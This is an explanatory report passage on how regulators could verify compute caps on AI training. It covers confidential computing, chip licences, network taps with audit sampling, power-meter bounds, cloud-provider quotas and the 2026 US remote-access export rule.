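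In 2026, AWS strengthened the part of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart on servers with its Graviton5 processor. It wrote a small component that handles all access to customers' memory and proved mathematically that the component behaves as specified. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof so far covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct, but Thompson's lecture described how a compiler could be tampered with. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would give them much more access than NCC Group had in 2023.

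AWS has also written the limits on operator access into its service terms, according to conference slides from AWS (2026). This gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks its promise. A regulator would have to negotiate a separate commitment, since these terms cover access to customers' data.

### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The servers have no remote shell (the usual tool for typing commands on a distant machine), no debugging tools and no general logging system. Only the kinds of records that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, every program must carry Apple's signature and approval for that particular server, and nobody can load more code while the server is running.

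Apple lists the fingerprint of each production software release in a public, append-only log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the signed reports from the available servers and encrypts the request only for those whose fingerprints match a listed release. A server running unlisted software may receive the encrypted request but can't read it. The phone is the verifier, and the user's request is the secret it withholds from unapproved machines.

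Publishing the software lets outsiders look for problems. Apple promises to release it within 90 days of listing the fingerprint, or sooner if the related updates come out first. A release could serve users for almost three months before anyone outside Apple has examined it, although Apple couldn't later deny having used it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how researchers can check the log for consistency and run a release on a Mac. Apple pays for important findings.

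Apple also has an outside company run a relay that hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for someone who controls a single server to steer a chosen person's requests to that server. Another outside company observes the inspection of new servers when they reach the data center.

Apple designed the first servers, signed their software and housed them. It also writes the phone software that determines which servers are trusted. If Apple added a release to the log that kept copies of requests, phones would accept it until someone noticed and reported it. The log makes such a release hard to hide, which is probably enough to deter a company that sells phones partly on privacy.

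In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers contain Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, and Apple keeps an append-only register of all the hardware. A root of trust is the chip, and its key, that a signed attestation report depends on. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest manufacturer couldn't vouch for such a part alone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

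| | AWS Nitro | Apple's own data centers | Apple's service on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the security hardware | AWS | Apple | Google, Intel and Nvidia |
| Writes or approves the software, and signs it | AWS | Apple | Apple |
| Houses the machines | AWS | Apple | Google |
| What an outsider can check | NCC Group reviewed the design; customers can check software in isolated areas called Nitro Enclaves | Phones check each server against the public log; researchers can inspect releases | The same, with a register of the hardware |

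The arrangement on Google Cloud comes closest to what a regulator would want, because the company that houses the machines can't approve software for them. If a regulator took Apple's place, the operator would need the regulator's signature to change the scheduler. But the regulator would also need a way to make the operator use only those machines.

### Why this doesn't yet limit anyone's computing

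AWS and Apple protect a customer's data from the operator, but a compute limit has to restrict the operator's own work. Apple's servers must run listed software because otherwise the phone won't send them data they can read. The imaginary firm already has everything it needs, because it owns its chips, training data and code. If it starts a server with unapproved software, the regulator can refuse to release a key, but the firm doesn't need one.

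Suppose the firm nevertheless agrees to run a scheduler that the regulator has approved, with the cap of 6 million GPU-hours built in. The scheduler manages all 512 declared servers, and each server proves once a day that it has loaded the approved software. Patching the admission logic would change the software's fingerprint, so the regulator would catch it. The regulator would also catch any attempt to switch enforcement off, if the approved software fixed that setting. This is an improvement over reading the firm's logs, but it has no effect on the 128 servers that the firm never declared, because nobody requests reports from them.

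A daily check may not even show what the declared servers do all day. If it comes at a fixed hour, the firm can train with its own software for 23 hours, restart with the approved version just before the check, and switch back afterwards. The forbidden run would then take about 74 days instead of 71. The regulator could check at random times, or have the approved software create a temporary key in protected memory and use it to sign a message every few minutes. A restart erases that key, so she would notice the interruption.

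The count of GPU-hours needs protection too. An administrator could restore last month's copy of the database, and the unmodified scheduler would then allow the same hours again. A hardware counter that can only go up would prevent this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such counters among possible components for verification.

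If the firm rents its machines, confidential computing can make enforcement harder. A neutral cloud company can't look inside a customer's encrypted virtual machine to check whether the customer is training a forbidden model, so it would need the customer to prove what was running.

Attestation binds the operator only if an unapproved machine loses something of value. A firm that serves other companies' customers could be denied those customers' data, but a firm that trains its own model for its own use depends on very little that an outsider can withhold. A chipmaker could reserve new drivers for approved machines, but the old drivers would keep working, so the only thing left to withhold is the chip itself.

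### Chips that need a licence

O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that work only with a valid licence, an idea they call offline licensing. Their report grew out of a workshop in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. In one possible version, the regulator signs a small file that allows a particular chip a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops when it reaches the limit. Nobody has to send it a command, and it needn't be online, because the firm can deliver the next licence by hand.

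The regulator would then no longer need to find every server, because an undeclared chip would have no licence and wouldn't work anywhere. The schedulers, logs and monitoring agents in the earlier examples couldn't stop an undeclared chip from working.

Choosing how many operations to license is harder. In the earlier example, the firm's 4,096 H100s can perform about 1.26 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the licences for that period add up to less than 10^25, the firm can't reach the legal threshold, but it loses a fifth of its capacity. The same limit would leave a firm with 100,000 H100s about 3% of its capacity. Since the chip counts all operations alike, a budget that covers a big firm's ordinary business would also let it reach the threshold.

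Limiting how many chips can work together would sacrifice less capacity. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypted connections between chips, which could be used to verify how a cluster is assembled and, if the law required it, to restrict its size. If the firm's chips would exchange data at high speed only within groups of 128, one group would need 32 times as long for the forbidden run, or more than six years. Scher and Thiergart's version relied on cabling and needed someone to watch the hall. With encryption, the firm couldn't get around the limit by adding cables, because chips from different groups would not communicate over them. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit, and a firm whose models need more than 128 chips to answer customers would ask for larger groups.

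A licence in the chip also wouldn't affect chips already in use, such as the H100s in the example. O'Gara and colleagues list several open problems: cost, lead time, the effect on daily operations, and the variety of chips and networks that a single scheme would have to fit.

Licence checks would sometimes block honest users. Google reports that most failed checks in its data centers come from bugs in software updates. Google can reinstall the software and move the work elsewhere, but a large training run often needs all its servers at once. If each of 512 servers had a one in 10,000 chance per day of being wrongly blocked, the firm could expect about four interruptions in a 71-day run. It could restart from a saved copy each time, but it would want a quick way to get a replacement licence, and the regulator would have to prevent misuse of that process.

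Whoever signs the licences also gains great power. A licence avoids the remote command that Nvidia objected to in kill switches, but refusing to renew licences would still eventually shut down a data center. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Countries that buy American chips may see little difference between a licence and a kill switch. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed mechanisms could extend government surveillance or expose trade secrets.

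They also see advantages for the industry. If governments could rely on chips to report or restrict their own use, they might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, and chipmakers could keep selling in those countries. Governments would need extremely high confidence to roll back existing controls, though, and would probably want other safeguards as well.

### Attestation for a whole data center

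Other proposals would make an entire data center verifiable. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already produce signed reports, but only separately. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining these reports in one system, and adding verifiable door controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. An outsider could then learn which machines are in the data center, what they have loaded and who has been near them, ideally without seeing the firm's models or all of its code.

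The cameras would show the regulator changes that no single chip can report, such as staff bringing in another rack, even if its servers never answered a challenge. Footage seems useful as evidence, since warehouse cameras recorded the label-swapping alleged in the Super Micro case. But the regulator would need her own access to the footage, and undeclared buildings would remain a problem.

Aarne argues that companies have commercial reasons to build such data centers, because customers and regulators could verify security claims continuously instead of trusting them. That seems right for a cloud company that wants cautious customers. The argument is less convincing for a developer that uses its data center only for its own work, and such a developer would probably have to be legally required to build one. According to Aarne, the technology still needs more research and, just as important,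 precise standards, because laws and agreements can't require something that nobody has specified.

### The limits under physical access

In 2025, researchers defeated several confidential-computing products using physical access to the machines, which a data-center operator has every day. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists affected technologies from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

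Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise protection against such attacks. Intel said its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and doesn't ensure that memory contents are unaltered or current. It said it had described these limits in 2021, and decided not to register the findings as a vulnerability. When the researchers extended their work to newer processors, Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. In September 2026, after further research, both companies again said physical access was outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

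This position is reasonable for the products' main market. A hospital that rents a server worries about hackers, other tenants and curious administrators, and can usually rely on the cloud company to guard the building. Intel advises anyone who depends on a signed report to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and notes that the report can help identify who controls the platform. If a compute cap applied to a firm's own machines, the firm bound by the cap would also be the one guarding them.

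Apple plans for a sophisticated attacker with access to a server. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival. It accepts that someone might still extract data from a few machines, but tries to prevent them from choosing whose data they get. This suits Apple's purpose because reading a few strangers' requests is worth little to most attackers. A firm that wants to exceed a compute cap doesn't care whose data is on which server. It would need to defeat the protection on hundreds of machines, which takes more staff and time, but it could do so undisturbed in its own building. The photographs and seals would help a regulator only if the regulator, rather than the firm, kept the photographs and inspected the seals on site.

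The hardware changes announced in 2026 solve only part of this problem. AMD presented a family of chips with a second layer of silicon that detects tampering and prevents the chip from starting if someone removes that layer. The chips are meant for defence systems, networking equipment and similar uses, not for training large models. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. Still, the design shows that a manufacturer can put such protection inside the chip's package, where a licensing mechanism would need it.

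Intel plans to retire SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel wants to improve attestation and extend TDX's protection to connected devices. Protecting connected devices matters for AI because most AI computation runs on accelerators. Intel hasn't given dates, and it doesn't cite security as the reason for dropping SGX.

Google announced its first system to offer confidential computing on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. An AMD processor checks each accelerator's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that key security details remain unpublished, so it is hard to judge how well the system would withstand physical tampering. More AI chips will be able to prove what they have loaded, but a verifier relying on that proof in the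 firm's own data center will also need to know who has opened the servers.

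## Measurements taken outside the operator's machines

A verifier who can't be sure who has opened the operator's servers can take measurements outside them, for example by tapping the cables that leave the data center or metering the power that enters it. She then doesn't have to trust the operator's scheduler, hypervisor or firmware, because none of them produces the readings. She has to guard some cables and meters instead of every server, but she also has to infer from the readings what the servers did.

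### A device on the outside link

An AI data center is of little use to its owner unless results leave it, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that monitors every link to the outside world. The device hashes the traffic in groups and sends the regulator only the resulting fingerprints. These are commitments like those in a tamper-evident log, but the device creates them instead of the firm. To limit the information that can get past it outside the hashed contents, the device also overwrites the parts of each packet (the unit in which networks send data) that a sender can choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

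If the firm built such a device, the regulator would worry about false fingerprints, and if the regulator built it, the firm would worry about stolen secrets. A chip that both trusted would solve this problem, but three decades of research on nuclear arms control have produced only extremely simple ones, according to Cankaya, who is also the lead author of the fingerprinting paper. Cankaya makes this point in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

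The design relies on optical splitters instead. In its simplest form, a splitter is a pair of glass fibres with fused cores, which copies the light from one cable into another. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The regulator's processor calculates the fingerprints, and a splitter gives the firm a copy of everything that processor sends. The firm recalculates the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice anything extra. The firm's equipment then passes the fingerprints on at regular intervals so that their timing can't carry a message. Another splitter lets the regulator check that they arrive unchanged.

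### From a customer's question to an audit

Cankaya builds a complete audit around such devices. He has rival states in mind, but the same steps would suit a regulator and a firm. Suppose a customer sends a question to the firm's chatbot:

1. The question enters over the tapped link and the answer leaves the same way. The device hashes both along with all the other traffic, without recognising where one message ends and the next begins.
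2. The firm and the regulator both store the fingerprints and note when they arrived. The firm also keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each stretch of it contained.
3. Weeks later, the regulator picks some of the fingerprints at random. Her request travels over a one-way link into a sealed auditing room inside the firm's data center.
4. The firm supplies the matching traffic and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
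5. At least three separate groups of computers check that this traffic produces the stored fingerprints. The firm trusts one group, the regulator another and a third party the last.
6. Each group runs the model on the customer's question again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
7. Each group also checks whether the rules allowed the job, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
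8. If all the groups agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

The regulator chooses which jobs to check only after the firm has committed to its records, so the firm can't prepare honest records for those jobs and false ones for the rest.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for the regulator to vet. Cankaya suggests pairing an untrusted fast chip with a small, simple, trusted controller. The controller passes the customer's question to the chip, withholds the recorded answer, and then compares the chip's answer with it. This way, a rigged chip can't just return the recorded answer.

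The comparison works only if an honest re-run gives the same answer. AI chips round their results at every step, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so the same question can produce slightly different answers. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the firm records the type of chip, the model, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment.

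He has shown this on one small language model with an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's arithmetic. The emulator is a slow proof of concept. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as the original calculation. Even then, re-running one request in a million would add only about 1% to the firm's computing bill.

### How many records to check

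If a fraction f of the committed records is false, one random check finds a true record with probability 1 − f. The probability that n checks all find true records is (1 − f)^n, so

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of the records false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
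|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so for a given f, 300 checks work as well for a firm that answers a billion requests a day as for one that answers a million. The number of checks an audit needs depends on how small a fraction the regulator wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the data center.

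A clean audit is much stronger evidence of honesty than clean logs. If the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the firm has falsified 1% of its records, and she checks 300 records at random and finds nothing wrong, that chance falls to about 0.5%. In the earlier example, clean logs lowered a 10% suspicion only to about 5%. Being careful does not help a firm that cheats, because it cannot predict which records she will pick.

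The formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If only half of them did, the chance of detection in the same example would fall from 95% to 78%. The regulator also has to sample records in proportion to the computing they represent, or she could miss a few very large jobs among billions of small requests. The altered scheduler mislabelled 1.0 million GPU-hours, 11% of the cluster's total, so 25 checks sampled by GPU-hours would give her a 95% chance of finding some of them.

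More checks don't help detect work that is missing from the firm's committed records. If all the committed records are true, f is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any number of checks. The firm's 1,024 unlisted H100s could train a model for months without making any committed record false.

The tap reduces this problem only for machines inside the building, since an undeclared site has no tap. It covers those machines' traffic whether or not they are on the firm's list, and the firm has to be able to explain all of it. But a training run can go on for weeks without sending anything out, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* claims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, not to prevent the work.

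### Re-running parts of a training run

A compute cap limits training, which is harder to check with outside measurements than answers to customers are. The fingerprinting paper deals only with customer traffic. To monitor training, Cankaya would either draw the monitored boundary around the whole cluster or also tap the links between its servers. Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record only random samples.

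The regulator can also check the firm's training records directly. Developers normally save snapshots of a model as it trains. The regulator picks two neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the training from the earlier one on the data the firm has declared, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Baker and colleagues attribute this method to 2021 work by Jia and colleagues and a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Shavit applied it to rules on large training runs. In his version, the chips also securely log values that the re-run must reproduce.

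A match between two snapshots doesn't prove that the whole run happened as declared, because a firm might construct a convincing record of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues list further tests to guard against such forgeries. The firm could be required to use verifiably random starting values and a verifiably random order of training data. The regulator could also test whether each snapshot performs unusually well on the data it had supposedly just been trained on, as real models tend to. Researchers have tried these tests only in a few experiments, and nobody has proved that they rule out every forgery. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

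Training is also harder to repeat exactly, because the outcome can depend on the particular hardware and its random behaviour. The regulator may therefore have to accept an approximate match. In some experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, which suggests that she could set a workable margin.

### Adding up the hours

Re-running the declared jobs can show that they are genuine, but not that they are the only ones. To rule out others, the regulator needs compute accounting. If she can confirm that 2.8 million of the declared cluster's 8.8 million GPU-hours went to customers, the remaining 6.0 million are too few for the forbidden run, which needed 7.0 million.

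Converting confirmed answers into GPU-hours is the weak point, as it is with customers' receipts. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1% to around 90%. If an efficient firm could have produced the same answers in 1.8 million GPU-hours, the remaining 7.0 million would be enough for the run. She therefore needs a good estimate of how fast the declared work could have been done.

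Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of undeclared work. Declared jobs may seem unnecessarily slow, the chips may use more power than those jobs need, or their detailed physical signature may differ from what the regulator expects. Power use is the easiest of these to measure because it takes only a meter on the power feed.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so total energy ought to limit total computation. A meter on the power feed measures the sum of two parts:

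energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The regulator sees only total energy use, which includes overhead such as cooling and the power that idle chips draw. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of differences in number format. The same meter reading can therefore fit very different amounts of computation.

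They summarise the uncertainty in a number called β (beta):

β = largest hidden computation that the power reading can't exclude ÷ the machine's declared capacity

Declared capacity is the most operations the machine could perform over the period in the number format the firm has declared. A β of 0.1 means that the reading is consistent with hidden work equal to a tenth of that capacity. β can exceed 1 because a chip performs more operations per second in some formats than in others.

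Hidden work needs both energy that the regulator could mistake for honest use and chip time that the declared work leaves free. β depends on whichever runs out first. If the regulator could establish that declared work filled the machine, β would be zero whatever the meter showed, which is a good reason to combine a meter with re-running that work.

The table converts the results for a cluster with a declared capacity of 10^25 operations over the period. The firm's 4,096 H100s would take about 29 days to perform that many operations at their full rated speed.

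| What the regulator has | β | Hidden operations she can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A meter and a confirmed number format, worst case | 1.16 | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| The same, as demonstrated with an adversarial schedule | At least 0.41 | At least 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Also a known clock speed and re-runs of the declared work | 0.34 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| All the restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues consider | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

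If a law forbids runs above 10^25 operations, then in the worst case the meter can't rule out an entire forbidden run in a single period. With all the restrictions, the operator would have to spread a run of that size over about 17 periods.

The conversion shows only the scale. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s, using the on-chip energy counter as a laboratory instrument. A meter outside the machine would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data center, where the operator can also choose how to spread work among thousands of chips.

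The figure of 1.16 is probably too pessimistic. It combines the conditions most favourable to a cheat, though a single schedule may not be able to achieve them together, and it counts operations that compute nothing useful. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, as training a leading model very likely would, β falls to 0.66. The demonstrated 0.41 is harder to dismiss because it comes from pairs of real runs that used the same total energy.

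The figure of 0.059 holds only if the regulator knows the chip's clock speed and where it keeps its data, and her re-runs match the firm's energy use to within a few per cent. The hidden work must also resemble one of two samples that Kimpson and colleagues took from a language model, and the chip must not have been sitting idle and cold. Nobody can yet deploy a trustworthy way to read the clock. Without that reading, β stays at about 1 even if the regulator re-runs everything the firm declared. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that for later research.

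### Secrets and false alarms

The traffic on the outside link contains customers' messages and the firm's trade secrets, so the regulator receives only fingerprints. But short messages are easy to guess from their fingerprints. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically choose from about 200,000 of them. If each fingerprint covered one token in a standard wrapper, the regulator could calculate all 200,000 possible fingerprints and find the token that matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating each fingerprint over 100 packets, which makes guessing impractical.

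The auditing room is a greater risk, because the regulator's programmable computers handle the firm's models and its customers' data there. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. He would guard the room extremely closely and disconnect it from every network except the links that both sides monitor, which is feasible because the room might need only three racks of equipment. A computer in the room could still send a signal by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

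The firm also has to keep all the traffic for as long as the regulator may ask about it. The fingerprinting paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs would require storing 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and the estimate is deliberately high. Customers' privacy may be the harder problem, since the firm would have to store old conversations it would otherwise delete.

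A failed check may have an innocent explanation, such as a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. If one check in 10,000 failed for such reasons (an invented figure), a regulator who made 300 checks a day would get about 11 false alarms a year from a firm that did nothing wrong. Cankaya warns that audits lose their deterrent effect if the firm can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, but that the agreement soon collapses if the regulator treats every failure as a violation.

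A firm that can't produce traffic matching a stored fingerprint has failed outright, but a re-run that gives a different answer has to be investigated, because the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear finding. He doesn't specify the steps, which he considers partly a political question. A sensible first step would be to repeat the failed check, since a random fault would probably disappear, while a false record would fail again.

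### Guards, costs and prototypes

The tap is useless if the firm has another way to get data out. Cankaya therefore assumes that someone continuously monitors the cables, the outer perimeter, the people who enter, and the equipment they touch. The regulator would install sensors to detect suspicious radio and sound signals, and inspectors would take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory. Guards can do much of this without understanding the firm's software, but they must do it constantly at every site. The firm may worry that some of them are spies. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the host country accompany inspectors throughout their visit.

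Nobody has built the complete device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The paper's estimate for a demonstration device is roughly the cost of a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Cankaya's goal is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has tested these figures in practice.

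Some of the components already exist. Researchers at Rice University built a device that cleans network traffic at high speed, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. The main technical gap is in the models' answers. If re-runs of those answers have to tolerate small differences, the differences could carry information. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the fingerprinting paper puts this leak at up to 40 megabits per second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Exact re-runs would largely stop the leak, so the design depends heavily on making them work at scale.

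Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it, might eventually replace the auditing room. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At that rate, 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day, and a day without failures would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules. He estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. The proofs also have weaknesses, and Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed them with little computation.

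### Six overlapping layers

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They drew on 18 interviews with experts and describe six layers:

- security features in the AI chips, including attestation
- network taps
- power meters and other physical sensors, combined with re-running
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

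They expect that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. Partial versions would still be useful in combination. If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a breach and failed independently, the chance that at least one detected it would be about 88%. This calculation doesn't hold if the layers share a weakness. A network tap and a power meter in the same building may depend on the same guards, and a firm that bribed them could defeat both. A whistleblower programme doesn't depend on the guards, so adding one may do more good than adding another sensor.

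Overlap also helps because measurements from outside are imprecise. Baker and colleagues think that taps and sensors suit situations where a small amount of undeclared computing does no great harm. The amount that is tolerable will probably shrink, since developers need less computing over time to reach a given level of ability. A 6% margin of error might be acceptable in the first years of a compute cap but too large later.

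More monitoring also increases the risk of abuse. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to the largest users of AI chips and require several parties to approve any action the system can enforce.

Some layers could be used sooner than others. Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Precise readings from taps or sensors might also require one device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. A regulator enforcing a cap next year would have to rely mainly on information from the firm's own staff while engineers built and tested the taps.

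## Cloud providers that enforce a limit on a customer

A regulator that must enforce a cap next year could also require the firm to rent its computing from another company. Suppose the firm sells its 4,096 H100s to a cloud company with which it has no other ties, then rents back 2,777 of them for 90 days. That gives it 6.0 million GPU-hours, the same as the old cap. The firm runs its own Slurm on the rented machines and has root access inside every virtual machine. It can raise its Slurm limit, patch the controller and invent job records, but none of these changes would give it more than 2,777 GPUs.

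The provider's control plane now enforces the limit, and the firm has no administrator's account there. To get more GPUs without paying for them, the firm would have to find a flaw in the provider's software or an accomplice on the provider's staff. Even when a customer rents whole physical servers without a hypervisor, the provider usually runs the management controller, the network and the power supply. A software quota, which gave no guarantee when the firm was the operator, therefore gives a fairly good one when the firm is a tenant, as long as the provider is honest and the firm has no other source of chips. Like the Slurm cap, the provider's quota limits GPU-hours rather than operations.

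### Record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues made the general case for using providers in this way. Governments learn about advanced AI mostly from what developers choose to report, and developers have growing reasons to obscure it. Other industries already have private companies that stand between the state and the people it regulates. Banks check who their customers are and block suspicious payments, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse boarding. A cloud provider could do three similar things for a compute cap:

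- As a record keeper, it stores who used how much computing, so that investigators can later connect a model with a customer.
- As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and whether the work looks like what the customer declared.
- As an enforcer, it refuses or withdraws computing from a customer that breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues add a fourth role, protecting models and data from theft, which matters less here. Executive Order 14110 covered only some of these roles. It set out to make US providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers and then add verification and enforcement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

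A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's files, because it has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues argue that this data is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job has used and whether it is a large training run or a service answering users. A training run typically keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily activity, and its servers exchange much less data.

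The provider can't tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test unless it has access to the customer's code and data. It can enforce a compute cap without that access, but it must be able to distinguish training from other workloads even when the customer tries to fool it, for instance by pausing a training run at irregular times or adding pointless traffic. Heim and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A provider could avoid the problem by counting every GPU-hour as training. That works for the firm with 2,777 GPUs, but it would be very restrictive for a company that serves hundreds of millions of users.

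Customers can also leave. Heim and colleagues say the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The United States has since tried to use its control over the chips to reach data centers abroad without waiting for other countries to adopt the scheme.

### The remote-access rule and its threshold

Chinese companies can't lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but for several years they could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the press release (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

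The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These customers are the governed parties, and the data centers are the operators. BIS is the verifier, but it gets much of its information through the companies that sell the chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the central provision, section 744.24. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data center that gives covered companies, now or in future, the use of more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, which BIS calculates for each chip from the manufacturer's own figures:

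TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in the format

For an H100 this is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The chip is twice as fast in an 8-bit format, but the format has half as many bits, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs would exceed it, as would five racks of 72. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have allowed each customer more than twice the threshold amount a year without a licence.

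Like a Kubernetes quota, the threshold limits how much computing covered companies can use at one time, not in total. A company with 757 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 386 days for a training run of 10^25 operations. The rule wouldn't stop that run, but most developers would find a model that took over a year to train badly out of date.

A data center can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", and a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule is harder to enforce against a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. If the customer connected the five sites,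 they might well count as linked, but each provider would see only an ordinary order below the threshold.

Going over the threshold requires a licence, and BIS decides each application case by case. The rule exempts computing used only in "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if someone files a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

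### Chips that are already installed

Export law normally applies when goods move, but a rented chip stays where it is. BIS therefore counts it as a "transfer (in-country)" when a data center starts using its chips for a purpose that needs a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Whoever possesses the chips must obtain the licence, even if someone else imported them.

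Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop providing the service or, in the words of the rule, "face future export restrictions". As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centers that its new guidance didn't require them to stop using the chips they had.

The threat of future restrictions may be a stronger deterrent than a fine, which the United States could find hard to collect from a company in Malaysia. But a data center that already has all the chips it needs can take more risk than one that wants the next generation.

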